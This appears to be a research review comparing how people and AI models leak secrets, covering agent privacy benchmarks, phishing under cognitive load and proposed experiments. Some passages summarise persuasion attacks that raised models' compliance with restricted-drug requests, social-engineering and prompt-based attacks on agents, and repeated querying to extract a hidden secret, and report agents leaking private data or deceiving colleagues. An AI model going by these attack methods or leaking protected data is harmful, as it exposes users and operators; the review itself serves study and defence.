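The subject of a model's work seems to affect disclosure more than the amount of work does. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, whose actions can reveal a secret without stating it. The average leak score was 70.7 when the agent's previous task had required the secret and 32.0 when it hadn't. GPT-5.6's leak score for a user's occupation was 100 after it looked up the user's job title and department, but 44.4 after it checked when the user's professional registration expired.

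The agents' notes may explain the difference. When the task required the secret, the agents wrote it down in 93% of sessions, compared with 26% when it didn't. Once they had written it down, they leaked it at similar rates, 81% and 85%. A staffing budget may therefore be riskier than a report on parking because the assistant is more likely to copy the layoff figure into its notes, even if the budget is no harder to write.

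The same pattern appears in what models state openly. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) gave models limits on how precisely they could disclose personal details. The violation rate varied widely between tasks, even for the same model under the same limit, and was highest when the task asked for the restricted detail. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) studied agents shared by several people at work. The agents passed on private information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated.

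These results fit the crosstalk prediction that work resembling the secret does the most harm. A simpler explanation is that the model received two conflicting requests and followed the wrong one, a mistake a person could make even with nothing else to do.

Demanding users create a similar conflict. GPT-5 disclosed more when Fu and colleagues had the user stress the task's importance and ask it to be thorough. The violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult, some of them private. Users who make such requests give the model more work, but they also ask it to include more.

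Disclosure can also have causes unrelated to the job at hand. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how further training on harmless material can make a model volunteer private memories, perhaps because it learns too general a lesson about being helpful. Yi (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, found that models made better decisions about sharing when the prompt clarified ambiguous details of the situation. A complicated job may leave more of these details unclear, so a model could disclose more even if it isn't short of capacity.

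The scoring can mislead too. In *AgentSocialBench* (2026), privacy instructions reduced leakage in some settings and increased it in others. In conversations with several parties, part of the increase arose because agents used vaguer wording, as instructed, and the judging model counted it as partial disclosure.

### Room to reason

Written reasoning can help a model check a message before sending it, but private data often appears in the reasoning itself.

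In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) controlled how long three open models reasoned about whether to share a user's details. If a model was about to stop early, they inserted a word such as "Wait" to keep it going. As reasoning increased from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers with no improper disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points on average, while the share of reasoning traces free of private data fell by about 12 points.

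This is the closest of these experiments to putting a model under time pressure. The user's details, the questions and the number of answers in which a model could disclose something all stayed the same. Only how much the models could reason changed, and they disclosed more in their answers when they could reason less.

With more reasoning, though, two of the three models also withheld more of the details they should have shared. They may just have become less likely to share anything, rather than better at choosing what to withhold. The repeated "Wait" may have contributed to this by suggesting that their first decision was wrong.

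In most comparisons, switching reasoning on also modestly reduces disclosure in the final answer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on the same 1,000 cases, in which they could combine information from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Reasoning lowered the share of answers that leaked from 89% to 81%. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found fewer violations in the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B. Sharma and colleagues found slightly more disclosure with reasoning in smaller Qwen models. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B disclosed 2.2% of private facts, compared with 1.8% without it, but it also shared more of what the task required.

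Reasoning can make a model disclose less in its answers but more overall, once disclosures in the reasoning are counted. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), switching on reasoning lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that disclosed protected records from 55% to 42%. But another 23% of its replies disclosed them only in the reasoning, which brought the total to 65%. Olmo 3 7B Think also reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions that were neither hard nor related to personal data.

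Telling models to keep private data out of their reasoning has had little effect. Green and colleagues told eight models to write placeholders instead of names and other details. Seven used them in about 1% of their reasoning traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5%. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, an instruction not to repeat personal data also made no significant difference. Hiding the reasoning from users helps only if none of it appears in the answer. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then continued reasoning in the visible answer and stated the age.

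Agents can also check for the wrong thing. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to explain a work assignment without revealing a colleague's wish not to be paired with someone called Bob. Before posting, they tended to check whether the message named Bob, but not what a reader could infer from it. Instructions to keep such matters confidential protected the colleague's wish, but also reduced the share of agents that deceived nobody from 38% to about 20%.

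Developers can train models to do this checking better. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, prompted models to reason about whether each piece of information suited the setting, then used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. The gains carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test of what assistants disclose through their actions. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompt without the training. Its violation rate fell from 28% to 22%, but the share of necessary information it passed on also fell, from 93% to 85%. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, trained models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers, which addresses the leaks that prompts have failed to stop.

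Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *1-2-3 Check*, tried to reduce the load directly. They divided the job among several agents, with one extracting the information and another classifying it as private or public, so that each had less to do. They report that this makes models follow privacy norms more reliably. But it also lets later agents catch earlier mistakes. Giving a single agent the whole job and the same number of checks would show whether the smaller load caused the improvement.

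## Does load make people, or models, easier to trick into telling?

Load may make people slightly easier to trick, but the experiments disagree, and most of them test whether people spot fraudulent emails, not whether they give away secrets. Some of the persuasion that works on people also works on models, even when the models have no other task. There is little evidence on whether extra work makes models easier to persuade.

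The employee who gives the March figure to a fake payroll contractor has failed to check who is calling, so load matters here if it makes people less likely to check. Most of the research uses phishing, fraudulent messages that try to get people to give up passwords or money, or to open a harmful file.

### Spotting fraud while remembering digits

Lu and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 977 participants in total, in which people judged emails while keeping something else in mind (Binghamton University, *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*). People remembering eight digits were worse at identifying phishing than people remembering two (LeadingAge Ohio, *Beware Phishing Scams*, 2025).

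*Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a summary edited with AI tools, gives a coefficient of only −0.124 for load in the first experiment (p = 0.049). If that coefficient is standardised, load explained about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy (0.124² ≈ 0.015). Other accounts make the effect sound large. Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, writes that accuracy "plummeted", and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites the experiments as evidence that load severely impairs detection.

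In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a short reminder to watch for phishing just before they opened the inbox. Their accuracy was higher (coefficient 0.230, p < 0.001), and load reduced it less. The reminder helped most with emails that promised a reward, such as a gift card. Emails that threatened a loss, such as a locked account, apparently made people suspicious even without the reminder. However, Binghamton University quotes one of the researchers, Jinglu Jiang, as saying that threatening emails are the hardest to detect.

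A reminder can raise accuracy without making anyone better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones. Psychologists measure that ability with d′, the score Gong used for the n-back task:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of fraudulent emails that a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of real emails that they flag. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

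Suppose someone flags 30% of fraudulent emails and 6.4% of real ones. Their d′ is about 1, and with equal numbers of each kind, they are right 62% of the time. A reminder that made them more suspicious of everything might raise the two rates to 69% and 31%. Their d′ would still be about 1, but their accuracy would rise to 69%. In a real inbox where one email in 100 is fraudulent, the same change would cut their accuracy from 93% to 69%, because they would flag many more real emails. The employee would make the equivalent mistake by turning away the real payroll contractor.

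### Working through a full inbox

Experiments that resemble office work have mostly found no effect of load. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues had 26 people organise an event using an absent colleague's inbox. Each person had 15 emails to deal with in one 15-minute session and 30 in another. Each session included two phishing emails, one of which looked more relevant to the event than the other.

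With 30 emails, people reported a heavier workload and spent an average of 11 seconds on each email instead of 21. But they didn't fall for more of the phishing emails. The table shows how many of the 26 people clicked on a phishing link or attachment.

| Clicked on | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| The more relevant email | 11 | 8 |
| The less relevant email | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of them | 12 | 8 |

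Relevance made a significant difference only in the busy session. Fewer people clicked on the relevant email when they were busy, so the counts don't support the researchers' claim in a later paper that people are more susceptible to relevant phishing under high workload. Busy people mainly seem to have ignored emails unrelated to their task. One person finished a quiet session early, went back to the leftover emails and clicked on links in the phishing ones.

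The later experiment comes closer to tricking people into telling. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) used more convincing emails and counted someone as phished only if they submitted details such as a password to a fake website, or opened a harmful attachment. Among the 78 people in the main analysis, those with 20 emails to process fell for an average of 2.71 of the four phishing emails and those with 30 fell for 2.60, a difference that was not significant.

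This was a weak test of load. People with 30 emails spent less time on each phishing email (19 seconds instead of 27), but they didn't report a significantly heavier workload. Many participants still blamed time pressure for their mistakes. Both groups had only 15 minutes, so both may have felt rushed.

Three other experiments also found no clear harm from load, though each has an obvious weakness. In *Eye tracking study to analyze context encoding during phishing decision making*, students who had solved 20 puzzles told phishing from real emails about as well as those who had solved two, but they had finished the puzzles before they saw the emails. In a 2020 experiment, 50 students sorted emails on one screen while rerouting trains on another. They did no worse with four railway lines to watch than with two, but everyone started with two and ended with four, so practice may have hidden any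 harm.

In the third experiment, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), 30 people tried to tell recordings of newsreaders from AI clones of their voices. A light memory task did not generally make the listeners worse at this, and watching related news footage while they listened made them better.

These results don't contradict Lu and colleagues, because small experiments can easily miss an effect that size. When two groups are equally large, a correlation r between group and score corresponds to a difference between their averages of

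d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

standard deviations. For r = 0.124, d is about 0.25. An experiment that compares separate groups would need about 250 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Experiments that test the same people under both loads need fewer, but the largest of those described here had only 50 people.

The instructions may also matter. Lu and colleagues asked people to look for phishing, whereas the office experiments mostly left them to notice it. Load can only disrupt checking that people would otherwise do. In the second office experiment, 56 of the 57 people with the lighter workload fell for at least one email, so they can't have been checking very carefully. Cane and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, because load stopped listeners from using the speaker's perspective only when they had a reason to try hard. But the students with the trains were also told to judge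 each email, so the instructions can't explain all the null results.

Outside the laboratory, people who are tired or stressed click on phishing links more often, according to *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study of 153 people (2023) found an association between clicking and one form of workplace stress. These are correlations, and stress may not be the cause, since stressful jobs may also involve more email and more pressure to reply quickly.

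### Why a busy person might be easier to fool

Lu and colleagues base their explanation on memory-for-goals theory, which treats an intention as a memory that must be active to affect what someone does. The intention to check emails for phishing competes with the intention to finish the report, so someone absorbed in the report may never think of checking. Co-author Milena Head told Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, that reminders work by bringing the intention back just before the person acts, and don't need to teach the person anything new.

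Zhuo and colleagues found some support for this. After their experiment, they told participants about the phishing emails and asked them to circle anything suspicious on paper copies. Participants found at least one suspicious detail in 383 of 408 cases (94%), so most knew what to look for but hadn't used that knowledge earlier. However, finding something wrong with an email is much easier after learning that it is a fraud.

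A busy person might also remember to check but do it badly. In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to arguments about university tuition while noting where flashes appeared on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The distraction apparently interrupted students' thoughts about the message, which were mostly objections when the arguments were weak and mostly favourable when they were strong.

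On this account, load should help a clumsy fraudster more than a skilled one. An employee under load might miss an odd sender address or a story that doesn't make sense. But if the story is plausible, even an employee who thinks carefully may find nothing wrong.

Busy people may also fall back on habits, such as answering anything that sounds urgent or official. Research that Zhuo and colleagues review found that people who receive more email tend to reply out of habit, which makes them easier to deceive with urgent requests. Fraudsters also rely on people's deference to authority. None of the experiments above varied both load and the sender's claimed authority, so they don't show whether busy people defer more.

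The success of reminders fits the first explanation best, but it doesn't rule out the others. A reminder might also make people examine a weak story more carefully or stop before replying out of habit. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying how plausible and how routine the fraudulent requests are.

### Getting people to talk without making them busy

A skilled interviewer can get information even from people who can give the conversation their full attention. Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War, did this by hiding what he wanted to know. He was friendly and seemed to know most of the story already. He rarely asked direct questions and instead made claims that prisoners could confirm or correct.

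Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues have since tested this approach on volunteers playing informants. Those interviewed this way generally revealed more new information than those asked direct questions. They also tended to underestimate how much they had revealed and found it harder to tell what the interviewer was after.

The employee could fall for the same approach even on a quiet afternoon. A caller chats about how hard the March cuts must be and adds that 5% of the staff is a lot of people to lose. The employee, assuming the caller already knows about the cuts, replies that it's twice that. The caller never asked for the number, so a reminder to be careful with requests for information might not have helped.

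Scharff's technique is almost the opposite of interviews that use load to expose liars, because he made the conversation feel easy. The technique doesn't depend on load, but load might still add to the danger, since a busy employee may lose track of what the caller has said and what the caller has only implied.

### Persuading a model

Persuasion also works on models that are under no extra load. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini with psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of human persuasion, including deference to authority and the wish to stay consistent with earlier commitments. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 72% of requests that used one of the principles and 33% of those that didn't.

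Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before they answered. Across 126,000 conversations about regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Appeals to authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Commitment had the largest effect, raising it from 47% to 83%.

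Knowledge at Wharton reports the smaller overall effect as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be true, but the earlier study also included a much milder request, the insult, which may explain part of the difference.

The size of the effect also depends on the requests. Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss, which left plenty of room for persuasion to make a difference. Persuasion might achieve much less against a rule that models almost always follow, such as the ban on stating a protected number in Fairoze and colleagues' tests.

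Models may also be sensitive to wording in general, not only to persuasion. When Meincke and colleagues made requests without persuasion, average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the framing. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

In the earlier study, GPT-4o mini agreed to insult the user 85% of the time when the user told it that it had only 60 seconds to help, compared with 13% when the user said there was no time limit. The model must have been responding to the meaning of what the user said about time, because mentioning a deadline doesn't reduce the calculation a model does for each token. A real deadline would affect a person differently, by leaving less time to think.

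Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and keep their commitments. Developers then train models on human ratings, which may reward the same politeness and cooperation. If so, a model can imitate how people respond to authority without running short of attention. The newer models' reasoning sometimes identified flattery as an attempt to influence them, but persuasion still worked on average.

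Researchers have also found that demanding or distracting requests can weaken models' safeguards. This is the closest match to the effect of load on people, but the extra work may not be the cause, because such requests may also look unlike the ones that models learned to refuse in training.

These experiments tested whether models would break a general rule, not whether they would reveal a secret from their context window. Tests of agents usually leave out persuasion. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) notes that most such tests use openly harmful instructions or instructions planted in material the agent reads, whereas a human fraudster would build up a story over a conversation.

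### Does it help to remind a model?

Like the people who could find the warning signs afterwards, models don't always use what they know about fraud. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports that some models identify phishing sites almost perfectly when asked, but can still go along with the scam when they work as agents with access to email and passwords.

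1Password, which makes a password manager, tested six models on tasks of this kind. Their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made at least one critical error, such as an action that would have leaked a password. After 1Password gave the models a 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats before acting, critical errors fell from 65 to 2.

The guide resembles Lu and colleagues' reminder, but it also taught the models what to look for. Also, a model that was never told to check for fraud hadn't forgotten to check. A reminder can make people suspicious of real emails, and a guide like this could similarly make a model refuse legitimate requests, so a test should count those refusals too.

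The wording of a model's instructions can make it much easier to fool. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that email agents could fail more than 97% of the time under instructions optimised to make them fail. The paper gives a failure rate of roughly 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing campaigns. This compares the worst case for models with typical results for people. People can do much worse when the emails are convincing, and in the second office experiment they fell for about two-thirds of the emails.

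To test a reminder fairly, an experimenter would give a model the same rule at the start of every conversation and repeat it just before the risky request in half of them. Mittal's experiment with writing instructions came close to this. Models complied better when the instruction was restated at the end of the prompt, but they also had less to write, so it isn't clear how much the repetition helped.

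A reminder would also work differently in a model, because the original instruction stays in the context window word for word, while a person's intention to check may fade. Repeating the instruction puts another copy closer to the reply, which should help if the model was giving too little weight to the distant one. It wouldn't help if the model was already giving the rule enough weight but treated a false claim about who was asking as true.

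The content of the reminder also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 left clearer traces of a secret number when given a long, emphatic secrecy policy than when given a short instruction, so repeating "do not reveal the layoffs" might make the finance assistant's avoidance more obvious. A reminder such as "Check who is asking before you share staffing figures" addresses the trick directly without naming the secret.

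### Knowing who is asking

An employee may answer a caller who claims to be a director because refusing could harm their standing at work. Or they may refuse because they could be fired for a leak. A model has no job or reputation to lose, so neither motive applies. If a claim of authority sways it anyway, the more likely cause is the patterns it learned in training.

Models may also fail to learn from earlier attempts. An employee who catches a fake contractor on Monday will probably be more careful on Tuesday and may warn colleagues. Unless an assistant has memory across conversations, it starts the next one with no suspicion, so the same person can try one story after another until one works. The operator could, however, use software to count failed attempts and block the account.

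The employee can also call the payroll company on a number they already have. The assistant usually has only text to go on, and a false claim to be from payroll can be worded exactly like a true one. When it is, the assistant can't tell them apart from the words alone, however much spare capacity it has.

People on the telephone increasingly have the same problem. In several of the studies that Gohsen and colleagues review, listeners correctly judged whether a voice was cloned 60% to 80% of the time, and in others they did worse. When one study cloned the voice of a professor the listeners knew, they recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time. The employee can still hang up and call back, but the assistant needs software that verifies the user's identity and passes it the result through a channel the user can't write to.

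## Which causes of human leaks have no counterpart in a model, and the reverse?

Brooding on a secret, wanting to confide it and getting tired have no close counterpart in a standard language model. Forgetting who already knows the secret has a counterpart only if several users share the model's stored memory. Models also have weaknesses that people lack. A chat model that chooses a secret itself can lose it between one message and the next, and a user can ask it the same question thousands of times from the same starting point.

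### Secrets that come to mind uninvited

People think about their secrets more often than they hide them in conversation. In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Slepian, Chun and Mason asked people about 38 common kinds of secret. In one study, people hid a given secret in conversation 1.77 times a month but found themselves thinking about it 4.24 times a month when they weren't hiding it. In another, the figures were 2.44 and 4.82.

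Daily diaries, which rely less on memory than reports covering a whole month, show the same pattern. In Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024), participants reported each day on their most important secret. On average they thought about it 2.50 times a day and had to hold it back 0.92 times.

Slepian suggests that secrets come to mind because they often concern unresolved problems and because the task of keeping them never ends. Being easily reminded of a secret may also help people conceal it when they need to, so brooding might prevent some leaks and cause others. These studies measured well-being rather than leaks. The more often people's minds wandered to a secret, the more they felt it harmed them, but how often they had to conceal it made no further difference.

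Brooding also gives people a reason to tell someone. According to Slepian, confiding in a third party usually goes better than people expect, and people who get support this way brood less. But if the employee confides in a friend from another department, two people have to keep the secret. Confidants are more likely to pass a secret on if they find it morally objectionable, as the friend might if the company were hiding layoffs.

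A standard model does no computation between requests, so it can't brood on a secret. An assistant that checks a user's email every hour returns to private material only because a schedule starts it and the software puts that material in its context window. A model would confide for the reasons people do only if telling gave it some relief. It might still share a secret for practical reasons, for example by sending the layoff figure to a second agent for help with the budget.

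The remedies therefore differ. The company could give the employee someone safe to talk to, such as a manager who already knows, while the assistant's operator can restrict which other agents receive the figure.

### Does keeping a secret wear people out?

In 2012 Slepian and colleagues reported that people who recalled a big secret judged a hill to be steeper than people who recalled a small one did, as if the secret were a physical weight. Pecher, van Mierlo and colleagues (2015), in *The burden of secrecy?*, repeated this experiment twice with larger samples and found no difference, even when they combined eight published data sets. *The physical burdens of secrecy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists two failed replications. Slepian's follow-up, *Exploring secrecy burden* (2015), also found no reliable effect of the secret's size, although people who were more preoccupied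 with a secret did judge the hill differently.

An experiment by Clayton Critcher and Melissa Ferguson is more relevant, because people had to hide something while they talked. Nautilus' *The Secret Costs of Keeping Secrets* (2013) reports that heterosexual participants who spent ten minutes in conversation without revealing their sexual orientation then did worse on a test of complex thinking than people with nothing to conceal. In the same series of studies, people who had kept a secret gave up sooner on a hand grip and wrote ruder replies to an obnoxious email. Critcher attributes these effects to the strain of monitoring what one says, even if the forbidden subject never comes up.

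If that is right, an employee who has guarded the secret all morning should be more likely to let it slip in the afternoon. But the argument resembles the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control and another does an easier task. Both groups then do a second task that requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

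Large replications have mostly failed to find this. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, did not reproduce the effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*. A later project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time.

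*The Triumph of Ego Depletion* defends the theory by objecting that the organisers of the first replication wanted a fast procedure, which may be too short to tire anyone. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, thinks the mistake was to treat depletion as different from ordinary tiredness, which affects everything a person does. Being discreet for ten minutes therefore probably does little harm, but an employee at the end of a twelve-hour day may still be less careful.

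A model does not tire with use, because its weights stay fixed while it works. The last conversation of the day starts with the same network as the first. Performance can decline within one long conversation, which looks like fatigue but is caused by the accumulated text. A tired employee might recover with a night's sleep, but leaving the assistant idle overnight would change nothing. Starting a new conversation with the confidentiality instruction at the top could help immediately.

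### Forgetting who knows

Nigel Gopie and Colin MacLeod (2009) introduced the term "destination memory" for remembering whom one has told something. They had people tell facts to pictures of famous faces and later tested whether they remembered which fact they had told to which face. People were worse at this than at remembering which face had told them a fact. Gopie and MacLeod think speakers concentrate on what they are saying and so take in less about the listener.

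Suppose the employee has discussed the layoffs with two managers who already knew. If the employee wrongly remembers discussing the layoffs with the colleague too, there seems to be no reason to avoid mentioning them again. Load could make this mistake more likely, because a busy speaker may notice even less about the listener.

A model has a written record of what it has told the user in the current conversation, but normally has no record of other conversations. It can't confuse one listener with another, but it also can't remember that it gave one colleague a different explanation. If the two colleagues compare explanations, the inconsistency could hint at the secret.

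A closer equivalent arises when a model serves many users from one shared memory. A director mentions the layoffs, and the software saves "10% cuts in March" without saving who may know. When the colleague asks about desks, the software retrieves that note as relevant and adds it to the model's context window. The result resembles a failure of destination memory, but the cause is a missing label rather than inattention to the listener. The software can store a list of permitted readers with each note and check it before passing the note to the model, which is more reliable than a person trying harder to remember.

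### A secret that nobody wrote down

A person hosting hangman thinks of a word and remembers it, but a chat model may no longer have its word by the next turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. The model picked "galaxy", but when the user asked whether the word contained an A, it reasoned from "jungle" and said no.

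Many chat systems discard the hidden reasoning after each turn, so the next turn starts from a conversation that never contained the word. The hardware may save the keys and values it computed for earlier text, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that these depend only on the text and the fixed weights, so they can't store a choice the model never wrote down.

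Baldelli and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any model that sees only the public conversation. Such a model draws its reply y from probabilities that depend on the conversation so far, H, and the new question, x:

y ~ π( · | H, x)

Suppose that "galaxy" and "jungle" both still fit everything the model has told the user, who now asks whether the word contains an A. The model says yes with probability q. If the original word was "galaxy", the model is right with probability q, and if it was "jungle", with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't be certain to be right in both cases. It therefore can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the word open and that every answer fits a word fixed at the start.

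The proof applies when the model has to choose the secret itself, a fixed rule determines the right answer to each question, and the model has no private text. Some newer systems do have private text. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI lets developers carry reasoning over to later turns, and newer Claude models keep it by default. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes the secret in it.

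The theorem also allows a model to avoid contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number and scores the player's guesses. Before each answer, a host with no number in mind could pick a random one that fits its earlier answers and score the guess against that. It would never contradict itself, and in simulations its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. But the number wouldn't be settled until the answers had ruled out all the others.

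ChatGPT's voice mode did much worse. In each of five games, it said it had picked a number and then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, and it then told the player that 73685 was wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover the layoffs, because the operator wrote the figure in a system prompt that the colleague can't see. It does cover decisions that the assistant makes privately. If the assistant is bargaining with a supplier and settles on a maximum price in reasoning that the software then discards, it has to choose a maximum again at the next turn, and a persistent supplier might benefit from that.

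Private notes can solve the problem. Baldelli and colleagues tested them by copying each conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked whether each of five candidates was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed, rejected the other candidates, and had not given the secret away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that passed, with and without short notes that the software prompted the model to rewrite at every turn. In the diagnosis task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

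| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, notes | Diagnosis, no notes | Diagnosis, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The notes worked less well when the models controlled the timing of updates. Qwen3-32B passed only 12% of its hangman games with this setup. Keeping all the hidden reasoning also worked well in hangman but required about ten times as much text.

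Four existing memory systems passed no more than 14% of hangman games, because they store what the user and model have said, not what the model has privately chosen. But one of them raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the diagnosis task from 26% to 50%, so for that task Baldelli and colleagues go too far in concluding that these systems do no better than a model without them.

Most of these failures made the models inconsistent without disclosing anything. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, tended to reject every candidate. A model can't leak a word it doesn't have, so giving it private notes fixes the inconsistency but makes a leak possible. Kocakir and Ugurdag warn that a model can reveal a number placed in a hidden system message when the user asks for it.

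They propose keeping the number from the model. A server picks it, scores each guess and sends the model only the score. Before the first guess, the server also publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the number and some random data. The hash doesn't reveal the number, but it lets the player check at the end that the number never changed.

The finance department could do something similar. The assistant would leave a blank in the report, and a program would insert the layoff figure into the board's copy. This works only if the assistant doesn't need the figure for its calculations.

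### The same question ten thousand times

Baldelli and colleagues could ask each copy of the model a different question because no copy had seen the others' questions. Nobody can do this with an employee, who would remember the first question when asked the second.

A user can do much the same by opening new conversations, as long as the system prompt stays the same and the software saves nothing between them. Suppose a question about the summer trip makes the assistant disclose the layoffs once in 10,000 replies. An employee with the same risk would almost certainly never disclose them, because nobody would ask often enough. But a user with a program that asks the assistant 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one disclosure.

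Repetition also makes faint traces easier to detect. If an observer can guess from one reply whether the assistant knows about layoffs, and is right 60% of the time, the majority of their guesses across 101 replies will be right about 98% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. If the observer misreads the same stock phrase every time, more replies won't help.

Developers can make a model always choose the most likely token, so the same wording should get the same reply. But the user can get a new reply by rewording the question. Limiting how many questions one user can ask across all conversations would be more effective, though several users could still pool their replies.

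The operator can also use repetition to test the model before users question it. If 30,000 test runs produce no disclosure, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. No company could test an employee so thoroughly. But the result holds only for the questions in the test, and a real user may think of one that is more likely to draw out the secret.

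### What doesn't fade

By May the employee might remember only that the company cut "about a tenth" of its staff. The assistant can state the exact figure as long as it remains in the context window. The confidentiality instruction normally stays there too.

The layoff figure and the instruction to keep it confidential can become separated when a conversation grows too long and the software replaces the early part with a summary. The summary might keep the figure because the report needs it, but drop the instruction. The assistant would then lose the whole instruction at once. To prevent this, the software can keep the instruction outside the part it summarises and attach it again after each summary.

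Once the company announces the layoffs, the employee also knows without being told that they are no longer secret, but the assistant may keep refusing to discuss them until someone removes the instruction or tells it about the announcement.

On the other hand, the operator can delete the figure from the assistant's conversation, notes and any saved memory once the report is finished, while the employee has to keep the secret until March. If the figure was never in the model's training data, the assistant then has nothing left to disclose, however often someone asks.

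## What experiments would test the parallel?

The most useful experiment would make the holder's other work harder without changing the secret, the length of the text or the number of chances to leak the secret. The designs below are proposals, except those with a cited source.

The closest published design gave people and models the same two tasks at once, but neither had a secret to keep. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked whether readers occupied with a second task rely on what is plausible instead of what the sentence says. Such a reader might take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender did the blending. They placed pieces of simple sums between the words of each sentence, which readers had to solve in one condition and ignore in another.

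Four of the seven models did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to do them, so the clutter was enough to explain the harm. Only GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to rely more on plausibility when they had to do the sums. Without the condition that let models ignore the sums, the extra task would seem to have harmed all seven.

The human half of the study was much weaker. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people and kept 14 after screening. The gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points with no sums, 3.5 when people ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them, but the sample was too small for a significance test. The analysis also left out every trial in which someone got a sum wrong, and people may have been most overloaded in those trials.

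### The core experiment

Suppose the finance assistant answers six questions from a colleague about matters such as desks, parking and the summer trip. In every condition, it answers each question with two sentences followed by a three-digit number, so the number of chances to leak stays the same. Scorers read only the first 40 words of each answer, in case some conditions make the model wordier.

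| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The model never learns the secret; it learns the secret with no order to hide it; it must not reveal the secret or hint at it; it must avoid anything associated with the secret |
| Other work | None; figures to ignore; figures to copy; figures to add up |
| Subject of the figures | Staff in each team; parking spaces at each site |

The instructions follow Holtzman and West. The secret should always be in the system prompt, because its position affects how easily it can be guessed. In their tests, the guesser matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 78% of the time when the secret was in the system prompt and 94% when it was in the user's message.

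A row of figures comes before each question. In the easy task, the model copies the last figure after its answer. In the hard task, it keeps a running total and writes the last three digits of that total. If it can ignore the figures or there are none, it writes "100". The three versions with figures have the same text except for one line of instructions, so prompt length can't explain a difference between them. Changing the labels from staff to parking changes the subject but not the sums.

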